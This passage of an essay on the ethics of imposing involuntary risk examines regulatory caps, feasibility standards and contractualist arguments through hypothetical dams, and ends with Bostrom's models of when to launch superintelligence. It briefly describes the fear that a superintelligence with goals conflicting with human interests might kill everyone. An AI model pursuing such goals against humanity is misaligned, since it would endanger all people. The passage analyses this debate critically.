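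The government may soon change how nuclear regulators use the framework. HSE (2025) was reviewing its guidelines on "as low as reasonably practicable" but did not intend to change the framework's principles. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), the work of a taskforce under John Fingleton, called for the government, rather than individual regulators, to define the national standard for tolerable risk. In March 2026 ministers promised an independent expert panel to review how regulators and industry interpret the framework, according to a statement in Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026). Voters can hold ministers to account more easily than they can regulators, but ministers who want more nuclear power stations also have an interest in a looser standard.

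### Rocket launches

Rules the US Federal Aviation Administration adopted in 2020 limit the danger that commercial space launches pose to the public. The expected number of deaths and serious injuries on the ground may not exceed 0.0001 per launch, and no member of the public may face more than a 1 in a million chance of death or serious injury. Essential staff at neighbouring launch sites may face up to ten times that risk.

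The FAA therefore protects both individuals and the population as a whole, and the two limits can give very different results. E adds a yearly risk of 1 in 500,000 for each resident, the same as two launches at the individual limit. But it is expected to cause two deaths a year, which equals the expected casualties from 20,000 launches at the collective limit. A government might approve E if it applied only the individual limit, but would reject it if it also limited the total.

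These limits do not cover passengers, who give written informed consent after the operator has told them about the known hazards and that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe. A flight that gave its passengers a 1 in 100 chance of death could be legal, but one that gave a bystander a 1 in 100,000 chance would normally not be. This difference in treatment comes closer than the other rules to the constraint's distinction between people who have agreed to a risk and people who have not.

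The limits apply to each launch separately, so the risks can add up. If a spaceport launched 100 rockets a year, each at the individual limit, the same neighbour could face a yearly risk of about 1 in 10,000, the most that HSE normally tolerates for the public. The limits also don't require an operator to reduce a risk already below them.

### Caps instead of prohibitions

| Rule | Who is protected | Effect of consent | Exceptions | Risks just below the limit |
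|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRP dose limits | Each person | None for ordinary neighbours; looser rules for some volunteers and carers | Medical treatment and emergencies | Reduce as far as reasonably achievable |
| HSE's individual limits | Each person | Unclear, but workers have a higher limit | Exceptional reasons | Reduce as far as reasonably practicable |
| HSE's mass-accident criterion | Everyone near a site | None | It is only a guideline | Reduce as far as reasonably practicable |
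| FAA launch limits | Each person and the public as a whole | Passengers are exempt | The FAA can grant a waiver if the public stays safe | No further reduction required |

Like the constraint, all these rules remove some options before anyone compares the rest. But they mostly cap involuntary risk rather than forbid it. The operators of nuclear plants and other regulated sources may together expose a neighbour to as much as 1 mSv a year without asking permission. Where consent matters, it usually raises or removes the cap. Capping risk instead of forbidding it spares regulators the veto and paralysis problems, but it leaves everyone open to some risk they never agreed to.

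Regulators' experience shows that a government can cap risk without halting industry. It is weaker evidence that caps require little sacrifice, because HSE derived its individual limits from the activities that were hardest to control, and most industries were already well within them. A region that had to give up thousands of lives to respect a cap would be in a different position, and HSE might well find exceptional reasons to ignore the cap in such a case.

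### Safe and feasible levels in American law

American laws on health and safety often require more precaution than cost-benefit analysis would. Keating distinguishes three standards in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*. Under the safe-level standard, companies must reduce a risk until it is no longer significant, whatever the cost. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, for example, requires "reasonable certainty" that pesticide residues on food will not harm anyone. Under the feasibility standard, companies must reduce a significant risk as far as they can without endangering the long-term survival of the activity. Under the third standard, cost-benefit analysis, they stop when another dollar spent on safety would prevent less than a dollar's worth of harm.

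Suppose a chemical plant's fumes would otherwise kill ten neighbours. It could install up to three filters, in order:

| Filter | Cost | Expected deaths prevented | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $20 million | 5 | $4 million |
| Second | $60 million | 3 | $20 million |
| Third | $200 million | 2 | $100 million |

The plant can afford the first two filters, but the third would put it out of business. At $10 million per life, cost-benefit analysis requires only the first. The feasibility standard requires the first two, and the safe-level standard requires all three even if the plant closes.

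Only the safe-level standard works like the constraint. The feasibility standard would allow the region to build dam B with a 1 in 100 chance of failure if engineers could not reduce that chance further without making the dam unaffordable.

Keating defends both stricter standards by arguing that avoiding serious harm matters more than providing benefits. Losing a leg or going blind damages almost anybody's plans, but the value of most benefits depends on what a person wants to do. For example, excellent hand-eye coordination is vital for a tennis champion but of little use to a law professor. Keating also objects to adding one person's losses to other people's gains as if a single person had both.

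Keating accepts cost-benefit analysis for damage that money can repair. In *Vincent v Lake Erie*, a ship stayed tied to a dock during a storm and damaged it. The court allowed the owner to save the ship but made the owner pay for the dock. Saving the ship was efficient, and the payment made it fair afterwards. Nobody can compensate a person who has died, so Keating argues that the terms must be fair before anyone imposes a risk of death. Fletcher's reciprocity test offers only compensation after the harm and includes no such argument.

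But Keating does not think individual consent can settle which risks are permissible. Modern industry exposes people to danger whether or not they agree, so Keating asks instead whether the terms can be justified both to those who impose the risk and to those who bear it. Someone could accept this and still allow the region to impose a small risk on a town that had refused it.

Masur and Posner (2010), in *Against Feasibility Analysis*, studied one rule from the American workplace safety agency and another from the Environmental Protection Agency. They concluded that the feasibility standard leads to both too much regulation and too little, and has no moral justification. Two hypothetical industries illustrate both errors. A rich industry can spend $300 million to prevent one death without endangering its future, so the regulator requires it to. A struggling industry could prevent 50 deaths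 for $100 million but would go bankrupt, so the regulator lets the deaths continue. If each life is valued at $10 million, cost-benefit analysis would reverse both decisions, provided that closing the second industry did less than $500 million of damage.

Keating can answer part of this objection. The feasibility standard covers only significant risks, so it would not apply to the rich industry if the one expected death came from a tiny risk to millions of people. The struggling industry is a harder case, because the standard protects an activity's survival even when it is hardly worth having. Driesen, whose earlier work Masur and Posner were answering, replies that it matters who bears the cost of regulation and that cost-benefit analysis has the same practical defects. The second point shows at most that neither method is reliable.

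Waisman (2014), in *Reasonable Precaution for the Individual*, tries to make the feasibility standard more precise. In Waisman's example, a city of five million people is building a bridge, and a $10 million safety net would save one of the 2,000 construction workers. If a life is valued at $5 million, the net fails a cost-benefit test. Waisman instead compares what each individual would lose or gain. The net would cost each resident $2 and halve each worker's chance of a fatal fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, a benefit worth $2,500 to each worker, so the city should buy it. Under Waisman's rule, spending on safety stops when it would cost each payer more than it benefits each person at risk, or when it would threaten the activity's survival, whichever comes first.

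This explains why many people would want the city to buy the net, but comparing individuals would allow each resident to pay up to $2,500, or $12.5 billion altogether, to save one expected life. Only the second condition would stop the city from spending that much, since the whole bridge costs $1 billion. Waisman is responding to the legal scholar Barbara Fried, who argues that any workable rule about risk must sometimes let small benefits to many people outweigh a serious danger to one. The example doesn't fully answer her argument, because a rule that never counted how many people paid or how many lives were saved would be very expensive.

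Draper (2016), in *Human Survival, Risk, and Law*, proposes using the safe-level and feasibility standards as "risk filters" to protect humanity from extinction or collapse. Draper says that Masur and Posner overlooked Keating's clear 2003 account of feasibility and instead attacked early versions of the laws. Draper would use the feasibility standard where the safe-level standard conflicts too much with people's liberty. That exception could defeat the filter's purpose for extinction risks, because the feasibility standard would let an activity that threatened everyone continue if nobody could make it safe without ending it.

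## Why accept the constraint: rights and justification to each person

Governments already cap some risks, but that does not prove they ought to. Someone who wants to build B can reply that the caps are mistakes or rough substitutes for counting expected deaths. Defenders of the constraint have two main kinds of argument against this, one based on the rights of the people at risk and the other on whether the region could justify the dam to each of them.

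### The argument from rights

1. Each person in the town has a right not to be killed.
2. Exposing people to a serious chance of death without their agreement infringes that right or a related one.
3. Benefits to other people do not cancel the infringement.

If these premises are true, the region wrongs the town by building B, even if the dam never bursts.

Few people deny the first premise, but there is disagreement about how strict the right is. Steigleder, whose ethics of risk draws on Immanuel Kant and Alan Gewirth, holds that most rights can give way to more important ones, so people may damage someone's property to save another person's life. But nobody may sacrifice one person for others, however many. In Gewirth's version, this absolute right protects innocent people from becoming "the intended victims of a homicidal project". The officials who build B don't intend anyone to die,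 so the right that protects the town must be broader, and a broader right is less obviously absolute.

### Whether a risk wrongs people who escape harm

B has a 99% chance of holding. If it does, nobody in the town drowns, and it is hard to say what the region has done to the townspeople.

The legal philosopher Stephen Perry sharpened this objection to the second premise. Suppose a toxin makes a quarter of the workers who breathe it seriously ill, perhaps because a quarter are susceptible and the rest are immune. The 25% figure then reflects doctors' ignorance of which workers are susceptible, and an immune worker was never in danger. Similarly, the rock under B may be sound or flawed, and the 1% may only reflect the engineers' ignorance of which it is.

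One reply is that a risk is itself a harm. As Steigleder recounts, the legal scholar Claire Finkelstein argues that an airline harms its passengers if it raises their chance of dying, even if they land safely. Her argument is more persuasive when something like a faulty engine actually makes the flight more dangerous than when the danger exists only in someone's estimate. It is also unclear how the risk harms a person who lives below B to the age of ninety, never hears about the risk and dies of natural causes.

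John Oberdiek has a different explanation, based on autonomy. Someone who hides traps around a walker leaves the walker fewer safe places to step, even if the walker never treads on a trap or learns that they exist. On this view, B takes the option of living safely in the town away from everyone there, whether or not the dam bursts.

Steigleder doubts that this covers every case, because workers who are immune to a toxin lose no safe option when they breathe it. Taking away an option also isn't enough to infringe a right. Workmen who dig up a pavement and fence off the holes limit where people can walk, but that alone gives nobody a right to stop them. The traps are objectionable because they could hurt someone.

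Steigleder prefers to derive the right against risk directly from the right not to be harmed. In one example, Smith finds a pistol and, without knowing whether it is loaded, aims it at Jones and pulls the trigger. The pistol is empty. Smith has still wronged Jones, even if Jones never noticed, because any reasonable person would have assumed that the pistol might be loaded.

This seems the best of the replies. A duty not to kill people would be worth little if it allowed gambling with their lives, and officials could not excuse B fifty years later by pointing out that the dam never burst. But on this reply, whether officials infringe the right depends on the evidence they had. If they had good reason to think a dam was perfectly safe but it drowned the town, they would not have infringed this right, though they might still owe the survivors help.

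### How great the risk must be

Smith's pistol is an easy case because the danger is large and Smith has no good reason to fire. In *Imposing Risks* (1985), Judith Jarvis Thomson discussed the much smaller danger of a gas stove, which might explode and kill a neighbour. If every such danger infringes a right, the paralysis problem returns.

Robert Nozick raised the difficulty in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a defence of individual rights and a minimal state. He could not see how a theory of natural rights could be used to determine which probabilities of harm are too high. A fixed limit on expected harm (the probability of a harm multiplied by its size) is hard to justify within such a theory, because under it stealing a single penny violates the owner's rights. If no certain harm is too small to count, it is hard to explain why a small expected harm shouldn't count.

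David McCarthy accepts that all imposed risks infringe rights, but avoids absurd results by denying that these rights are absolute. A cup of tea can then justify the tiny risk from the stove. This preserves the second premise but weakens the third, because if tea can justify a very small risk of death, saving 400 lives may justify a 1% risk. *Rights Against High-Level Risk Impositions* (2019) holds instead that only high risks infringe rights. The right can then be stronger, but this view needs a line between high and low risks. A 1 in 100 chance of death is presumably above the line, while 1 in 10,000 is harder to place.

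For Steigleder, whether a risk is permissible depends on more than its probability. A risk is generally permissible if banning it would restrict people's freedom too much compared with the danger to others. This includes risks of harm that is minor or that someone can make good. A person may drink coffee over a borrowed book if they can afford to replace it, but not if it is a first edition with a personal dedication. Potentially deadly activities, such as careful driving, are also generally permissible if people can control them well enough to be confident of avoiding an accident. Steigleder counts other risks as generally impermissible, including any that could kill a great many people, even if they seem controllable.

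By this standard, B and C both need a special justification. So does E, because the harm from pollution builds up from many emissions and isn't under any one person's control. But the test still needs a threshold. Careful drivers sometimes kill people, so "confident" must mean that the chance of an accident is low enough.

### Whether benefits to others can justify the risk

Steigleder recognises three justifications for imposing a generally impermissible risk. The first is that the people exposed have given informed and voluntary agreement, which covers D. The second is that a more important right takes priority. The third, which Steigleder calls "normative inevitability", applies to social practices that prevent greater risks and protect everyone's rights better overall. Society must also support the people who are harmed.

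E can meet the third condition if its benefits reach everyone equally, because it lowers each resident's overall chance of death. B cannot meet it, because it imposes risks on one group merely to reduce the risks of others, which Steigleder says nobody may do.

The difficulty is that the 400 people who need the dam also stand to lose their lives. Steigleder allows that a very good chance of saving many people might justify exposing others to a smaller risk of death. B appears to qualify, since it will save 400 people and probably kill nobody. But Steigleder allows this only in emergencies, not for practices that endanger people permanently.

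The case against B depends heavily on that restriction. The restriction makes sense where the region has time to find a safer policy, such as E. It is much harder to justify to the 400 if the only alternative is to do nothing. To reject B even then, a defender of the constraint must argue that endangering the town is so much worse morally than failing to save the 400 that 100 expected deaths in the town outweigh 400 deaths elsewhere.

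Steigleder gives more weight to risks that could destroy something a whole society depends on, such as its climate, power supply, financial markets or legal system. Damage to these systems can spread and reinforce itself. Steigleder therefore recommends erring toward too much prevention rather than too little, unless prevention could also cause a catastrophe. This supports extra caution about some large disasters, but it does not give individuals a right to veto a policy.

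### Hansson's fair systems of risk

Hansson defended a weaker claim in 2003. He argued that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that this right is overridden if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the exposed person. A later version, which Morgan-Knapp quotes, also requires that the exposed person accept the system by using its advantages and have as much influence over the exposure as everyone in a similar position could have without losing the benefits.

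E could pass this test if everyone gets safer and has an equal say in how the region runs its power plants. Nobody needs to have agreed to E in particular. B fails if we judge it alone, because the town gets no water, but it might pass as part of a larger system.

Suppose the region consists of 100 towns with 10,000 people each, and builds a dam like B above every town. Each dam saves 400 people in the other towns. Each resident faces a 1% chance of death from the local dam, but the other 99 dams lower their chance of death by 4 percentage points, for a net reduction of 3 points. Hansson's principle could allow this system, but the constraint would forbid every dam if officials applied it to one dam at a time. If they applied it to the whole programme and counted every cause of death, they would find that they had not shifted risk onto anyone.

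The size of the system therefore matters. Hansson thinks judging each risk separately would forbid too much, and that no regulator could account for every risk in society. He proposes judging whole sectors, such as transport or health care. Morgan-Knapp replies that some people still lose. The Amish, a Christian community that travels by horse and buggy, face danger from cars and planes but get little from modern transport. It is also unclear why the unit should be transport rather than roads alone, or transport and storage together. A government that wanted to build B could look for a sector large enough to include some benefit to the town.

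### Justification to each person

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism offers another argument against B. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon holds that an act is right only if it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Unlike hypothetical consent, this doesn't depend on predicting what someone would say. It depends on whether they have a good enough reason to object. The argument against B goes as follows:

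1. The region must be able to justify its policy to every person it affects.
2. Officials must compare one person's objection with another's, and may not add up many people's smaller objections to outweigh a larger one.
3. Each person in the town has a stronger objection to B than anyone has to some alternative.

It follows that the region may not build B.

The argument depends on the ban on adding up different people's losses. Scanlon imagines that Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station, in severe pain. Rescuers can free him at once by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for twenty minutes, or leave him there for an hour until the match ends. Scanlon thinks they must free him at once, even if hundreds of millions of people are watching, because each viewer loses only a little entertainment and no one person suffers all those losses.

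Critics object that numbers matter when many people could die. Scanlon lets the number of people break ties between equally strong objections, so a rescuer may save five people instead of one. But it is still hard to believe that saving one life is always more important than preventing any number of injuries slightly less serious than death.

The third premise causes the most trouble in cases of risk, because people's objections can be based on their prospects before anyone knows the outcome (the ex ante view) or on the harms they eventually suffer (the ex post view).

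Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) explains the difference with an example from Johann Frick, a leading defender of the ex ante view (Aaron James defends a similar approach). In the example, a virus will kill a million children unless a government gives them one of three vaccines.

| Vaccine | Effect | Strongest objection ex ante | Strongest objection ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Every child lives but loses the use of one leg | A paralysed leg | A paralysed leg |
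| Second | Each child has a separate 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, and the rest are unharmed | A 1 in 1,000 chance of death | Death |
| Third | 1,000 known children die, and the rest are unharmed | Certain death | Death |

On the ex ante view, we should choose the second vaccine. On the ex post view, we should choose the first, because somebody will almost certainly die if we choose either of the others.

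Frick defends the ex ante choice by considering one child at a time. Suppose a healthy life is worth 10 to Ann, life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, and death is worth 0. The first vaccine gives her an expected value of 8. The second gives her 0.999 × 10 = 9.99, so someone who cared only about Ann would choose it. The same is true of every other child. It seems odd to say that justice requires a choice that is worse for each of the million children.

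### What the two views say about B and E

Suppose that the 400 lives B saves are spread evenly over the other 990,000 residents, and that E's benefits and pollution reach everyone equally. Building E instead of B raises the chance of death by about 1.1 in 10,000 for each person outside the town and lowers it by about 103 in 10,000 for each person in the town. The strongest ex ante objection to B is therefore about 90 times as strong as the strongest objection to E. On the ex ante view, the region should build E, even though 99 times as many people would prefer B.

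The ex post view is less helpful to the town. E will almost certainly kill somebody, and that person's objection could not be much stronger. If E only made electricity cheaper, this view would forbid it, however much money people saved. But E also saves 390 lives, so somebody will die whether the region builds it or not. Scanlon's tie-breaking rule would then favour building it.

B has only a 1% chance of killing anyone. Rüger thinks the most plausible ex post view would consider how likely it is that there will be enough victims to decide the matter. This may make B easier to justify than E.

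Neither view gives a reason to care that B would kill the whole town at once. A resident's ex ante objection is the same whether or not the neighbours would die too. Ex post, the shared risk can count in B's favour. If 10,000 people faced independent 1 in 100 risks of death, at least one death would be almost certain, whereas a single dam with a 1 in 100 chance of killing them all leaves a 99% chance that nobody dies. Contractualism may support a personal cap, but a disaster cap needs another argument, such as the value of the community that the flood would destroy.

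### What happens when people learn who will die

The ex ante view protects the town less if officials know whom a policy will save. Suppose 400 identified patients will die without help. B would save them all, and E would save 390. The other ten can object that E leaves them to certain death, while each person in the town faces only a 1 in 100 chance of death under B. If officials simply minimise the strongest ex ante objection, they must build B, and they would have to even if only one identified patient depended on it.

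Frick recognises a similar problem. A company can either rescue a trapped miner, Jones, or spend the money on making the mine safer for 100 other workers. The safety work would cut each worker's risk of death from 3% to 1%, saving two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, who has the strongest individual claim. But with 1,000 workers, the safety work would save twenty lives on average, and Frick thinks that a large enough number of expected deaths would override the contractualist verdict, so the company should let Jones die.

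Rüger objects that this exception makes contractualism unacceptably ad hoc, and that the ex post view could borrow it. The exception also seriously weakens contractualism as a defense of the constraint, because a large enough total could then justify B. A defender could answer that building B endangers the town, whereas building E only fails to save ten patients. That may be right, but it relies on a difference between harming and failing to help that comparing the sizes of people's losses doesn't explain.

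Knowing who the victims will be can also change the verdict on E. Suppose 100 residents carry a gene that makes the pollution fatal, but nobody knows who they are. Everyone faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, and the plant is permissible ex ante. If a blood test then identifies the carriers, each can object to certain death, and the plant becomes impermissible, even though the number of deaths is the same.

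Frick says that the government doesn't have to pay for an extremely expensive test. This is reasonable, but it doesn't remove the problem where information is simply unavailable. Rüger gives the example of a villain who has put 26 hostages in separate boxes and forces someone to choose between two ways of shooting at them. One kills the person in the last box. The other leaves the people in the remaining 25 boxes slightly disfigured. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the last box, the ban on adding requires saving Zeta. If nobody can see who is in which box, the calculation changes:

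- Shooting at the last box gives each hostage an expected value of (25/26) × 10 ≈ 9.62.
- Shooting at the other boxes gives each hostage (1/26) × 10 + (25/26) × 9.5 ≈ 9.52.

On the ex ante view, we should now kill the person in the last box. Rüger regards this as the kind of aggregation that contractualists set out to avoid. A defender can reply that every hostage would choose the same gamble, but that reply loses its appeal once someone opens the last box.

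Steuwer, in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, proposes discounting objections by objective risk instead of by what people know. The carriers could then object to certain death even before a test identified them. But this requires distinguishing real chance from ignorance, and officials may be unable to tell whether B's danger comes from future weather or from a flaw already in the rock.

### Fried's dilemma

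Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that contractualists have no workable position between judging policies ex post and judging them ex ante. Under ex post judgment, the person who would die can veto almost anything, while under ex ante judgment, people in similar positions will usually choose whatever has the highest total expected benefit. E illustrates the ex ante problem because it improves each resident's chance of survival by 2.9 in 10,000, which across a million residents gives its net figure of 290 lives.

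Fried thinks contractualists often conceal the problem by treating harm that is certain differently from harm that is only risked. Scanlon would interrupt a football broadcast to rescue Jones, but he would let a company build transmission towers if it takes precautions and the workers consent, even though some of them will probably suffer injuries as bad as Jones's. He distinguishes accidents from refusing to help someone in need. Fried suspects the real difference is that we know about Jones's injury in advance.

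That difference depends on how someone describes the case. If a vaccine has a 1 in a million chance of killing each person, and 10 million people receive it, about ten will die. A doctor giving one injection runs a tiny risk of killing the patient, while a government starting the programme can be almost certain that some people will die, although the injections are the same. An intended harm is never quite certain either, since a gun held to someone's head may misfire.

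Fried finds the same instability in an example from Frances Kamm. A town allows its ambulances to speed because this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. Kamm accepts the policy, since it improves everyone's chances. But she denies that the town may make drivers promise not to brake for a pedestrian whenever braking would result in the deaths of five patients. When a driver faces that choice, the risk is no longer in the pedestrian's interest. Fried asks why this later point of view should prevail over the earlier one, when the pedestrian is the same person at both times.

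The dilemma weakens the case against B less than it weakens contractualism in general. People in the town know beforehand that they will bear the risk and get none of the water. Fried accepts that giving a veto to people whose prospects are much worse than others' would be a real and desirable alternative to adding up benefits. But she objects that such cases are uncommon, and she guesses that contractualists will abandon the veto if keeping it means giving up too much. A later chapter, *Can Contractualism Be Saved?*, also argues that the ex ante view applies to only a small set of artificial cases.

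This seems too pessimistic about large installations. Engineers can often map the land that a burst dam would flood, and people who live beside a reactor know it. But Frick's treatment of the thousand miners suggests that Fried may be right about the cost. An ex ante argument against B also doesn't extend to every catastrophe. If a policy had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone on Earth but improved each person's prospects overall, nobody would have an ex ante objection to it.

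### Morgan-Knapp's reply

Morgan-Knapp answers Fried by concentrating on cases with identifiable expected losers. Suppose a factory gives each of a million people a 1 in 500,000 chance of fatal cancer, so that it is expected to kill two of them. If each person's expected benefit outweighs the risk to them, nobody has a reasonable ex ante objection, and contractualism agrees with cost-benefit analysis. But if some people can expect to lose, gains to others cannot make up for their loss. Regulators should therefore allow the factory only on terms that leave nobody with worse prospects.

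This difference affects how much safety regulators require. Suppose a gas company wants to use a cheaper well casing that is more likely to leak. Cost-benefit analysis counts the savings to investors and customers, but under Morgan-Knapp's rule those savings don't count in favour of exposing a neighbour who gets none of them. The company must use a safer casing or give the neighbour a benefit large enough to offset the danger. Compensation could also justify exposing the Amish to the small risk from falling planes, since a tax on air travel could pay for medical care or schools that leave them better off overall.

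One objection is that companies will put dangerous projects near poor people, who need less money to be better off overall. Morgan-Knapp replies that these people would expect to gain from the arrangement, and that governments should correct past injustice through their policies as a whole. But the poorest places might still bear most of the danger.

A more basic problem is that being worse off isn't always a good enough reason to reject a policy. Suppose again that E saves only patients on ventilators, at a small risk to everyone else. The healthy residents expect to lose, but the patients would lose far more without the plant. If contractualists compare the two groups' objections, they may conclude that the patients should get their electricity even if nobody can afford to compensate the others. Morgan-Knapp's rule would forbid this, because it compares each person's prospects with and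 without the plant, not one person's loss with another's.

B fails under either approach if the government offers the town nothing, though a large enough payment could satisfy Morgan-Knapp's rule without anyone's consent.

### Gun and Box

Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, offers another reason for contractualists not to judge policies by expected deaths alone. Zameska uses two cases, between which someone must choose:

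- **Gun:** fire a six-chamber revolver once at a person, with one bullet somewhere in the cylinder.
- **Box:** destroy a closed box that has a 1 in 6 chance of containing a person.

Box and Gun each have an expected death toll of one-sixth. Steuwer formulated a principle under which we should treat them alike, because they differ only in how the possible deaths are distributed. Zameska, who adopts the ex post view, argues that contractualists must choose Box. If the box contains someone, either choice is justifiable, because two people have equally strong claims. If the box is empty, firing the gun endangers a real person and protects nobody. Choosing Box is therefore sometimes more justifiable than choosing Gun and never less so.

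The argument assumes that we owe justification to actual people. The person facing the gun certainly exists, though they may survive. In Box, there may be nobody who is owed a justification.

This doesn't help the region choose between B and E, because both policies endanger people who certainly exist. But suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that 10,000 unknown people live in a remote valley, and a new reservoir would certainly drown them. The expected number of deaths is 100, the same as for B. Zameska's reasoning seems to favour flooding the valley over endangering the town. That would be hard to accept if officials had never checked whether anyone lived there.

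Steigleder's pistol case suggests a reply. If we judge people by what they could reasonably assume when they acted, someone who fires the gun can say to the victim, "The other person faced the same chance of death, as far as I could tell." That is still a reason even if the box turns out to be empty. Zameska would answer that an imaginary person cannot justify endangering a real one. But nobody knew that the person was imaginary, and a decision procedure can only use what people know when they act.

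The problem is worse in another version, where there is a 1 in 6 chance that the box contains 100 people. Destroying the box then has an expected death toll of almost 17, a hundred times that of firing the gun, yet Zameska's view still seems to favour destroying it. Zameska attributes this to the fact that contractualists generally refuse to add up claims, and accepts that it may count against contractualism. For cases with unequal harms, Zameska suggests that contractualists might discount a claim by the chance that nobody exists to make it. Defenders of the constraint would have to be careful with that suggestion, since it could weaken the protection of future people.

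### When compensation is impossible

Money can sometimes compensate for the harm an accident causes. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, argues that we need a principle of compensation for people who suffer severe harm from beneficial activities through no fault of their own, and that the ex ante view often cannot justify one. Someone whose prospects were excellent before an accident may still need help after it.

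Morgan-Knapp proposes ways to make sure the money is available. Companies could be liable even when they weren't negligent. But a disaster may bankrupt the company that caused it, so regulators could make companies buy bonds in advance to cover the worst possible accident. If no accident happened, the bondholders would get their money back with interest.

For B, bonds worth $100 billion would cover 10,000 deaths at $10 million each. With a 1% chance of losing all of it, the expected loss would be $1 billion. The bonds would provide the money but wouldn't settle whom to pay, since, as Morgan-Knapp acknowledges, a payment that arrives after an almost instant death does nothing for the victim.

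The region could pay people before it builds the dam. Nozick gave two reasons not to let people cross others' boundaries whenever they pay full compensation, and both apply to payments for risk. If anyone could break another person's arm and pay for it, people would live in fear, including many who were never attacked, and so never paid. Full compensation would also leave the victim no better off, so the other party would keep the entire gain. Suppose $1 billion would exactly make up for the town's risk, and the water is worth $4 billion to everyone else. A forced payment of $1 billion would leave the others with a gain of $3 billion, while free bargaining might give the town a share of it.

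Nozick also thought that people who ban a risky activity must sometimes compensate those whom the ban disadvantages. His example was an epileptic who is forbidden to drive but might never have caused an accident. By similar reasoning, the town might owe something to the people who lose the dam. But if 400 of them die without it, the town cannot compensate them either. Money cannot replace a life, which counts against imposing the risk on the town and planning to compensate for any deaths later, but this doesn't show that the townspeople's lives matter more than those of the 400.

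Compensation may be impossible after a larger catastrophe. Steigleder expects society to act as an insurer for people harmed by practices that benefit everyone. A region of a million people could compensate the families of E's 100 victims, but it could not do so after a disaster that destroyed its economy, its courts and the companies that had bought the bonds. If humanity became extinct, nobody would be left to pay or be paid. People could be protected against such a loss only beforehand, through a limit on the risk or the power to refuse it.

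## The case for weighing total benefits, and the dispute over superintelligent AI

If the region refuses dam B and does nothing, 400 people whom B would have saved will die. They did not consent to die, any more than the town consented to the dam. This is the main objection to the constraint from consequentialists, who judge a policy only by its results.

On their view, the constraint is biased towards the status quo. Officials must ask the town before they endanger it, but they need nobody's permission to leave the 400 without water. Doing nothing is also a choice, and it leads to 400 deaths, while building B leads to an expected 100.

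A fixed limit can even harm the people it is supposed to protect. If power plant E's benefits and pollution reach everyone equally, it lowers each resident's chance of death by 2.9 in 10,000. The personal cap still forbids it, because the cap counts only deaths from pollution. If D were unavailable, the region would have to do nothing, and every resident would be in more danger than with E.

The "no expected losers" rule would allow E, because it counts deaths from every cause. But it would also let a government impose a deadly risk on people who all objected, if it had calculated that they would be better off.

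### Two replies

One reply is that killing people is worse than failing to save them. If B bursts, the region will have killed the town's residents, whereas if it never builds B, it will only have failed to save the 400. Unruh's boulder example supports such a difference but doesn't establish how large it is. Not building B is justified only if a death the region causes counts for more than four deaths it fails to prevent. If B saved 4,000 people, each death caused would have to count for more than forty. Any fixed number turns the constraint into a heavy penalty that large enough benefits can outweigh.

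To keep the constraint, its defenders have to say that no number of lives saved would justify breaking it. That is hard to accept if B would save a million people. Many people who believe in rights would make an exception at some point, but then they need to say where. The distinction is also weaker for governments than for bystanders, since a government that runs the water supply is already responsible for whether people have water.

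The other reply is that the town bears the risk of a flood so that other people can have water, and gets nothing in return. This explains what is wrong with B better than the first reply does, but it doesn't apply when the people at risk also stand to gain. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, superintelligent AI is such a case.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Superintelligence is, roughly, AI that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task. Some people fear that such a system's goals might conflict with human interests and that it might kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think this is almost certain, call for a global ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom (2026) answers in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 170,000 people die every day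 from disease, ageing and other causes, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

Critics often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks it is more like risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during the operation but will certainly die soon without it.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have 40 more years to live on average. If the launch succeeds, they have 1,400. If it fails, which has probability x, everyone dies at once. Launching raises life expectancy when

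(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, and therefore x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

Both inputs are rough. Bostrom gets 40 by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a global life expectancy at birth of about 73. This probably underestimates the years people have left, because anyone who has reached 30 has already survived the dangers of childhood. The 1,400 comes from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which is 0.05% to 0.08% a year. If the rate stayed at 0.07% for life, people would live about another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

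Correcting these figures barely changes the result, which depends far more on whether superintelligence would stop people ageing and on how much people care about years in the distant future. Bostrom considers a gain of only 20 years, and some of his later models discount the future by 3% a year. The other rows below apply the same method to different assumptions.

| Assumption | Launching is worthwhile if the risk is below |
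|---|---|
| 40 years without superintelligence, 1,400 with it | 97% |
| 50 years without it, 1,400 with it | 96% |
| 40 years without it, 60 with it | 33% |
| Even if the launch succeeds, only a 1 in 100 chance of getting 1,400 years instead of 40 | 25% |
| 40 and 1,400 years, discounted by 3% a year | 44% |

These limits are lower, but all of them are far above anything a safety regulator would allow.

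Bostrom denies that the model shows a 97% risk to be acceptable. In an online reply to a critic, he said it shows only that, under its assumptions, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below 97%, and that the model leaves out many important factors. The paper says that the analysis does not, on its own, support any particular policy.

### How long to wait

The choice is rarely between now and never, since safety research may lower the risk over time. In Bostrom's next model, 2.5% of people die each year before the launch, about 0.07% die each year after a successful one, and the risk of a failed launch shrinks at a steady rate. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. His solution implies that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

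(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after, and r is the rate at which the risk shrinks. The table assumes that the risk starts at 50%.

| Yearly reduction in the risk | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 5% | 32% | 9 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9 years |
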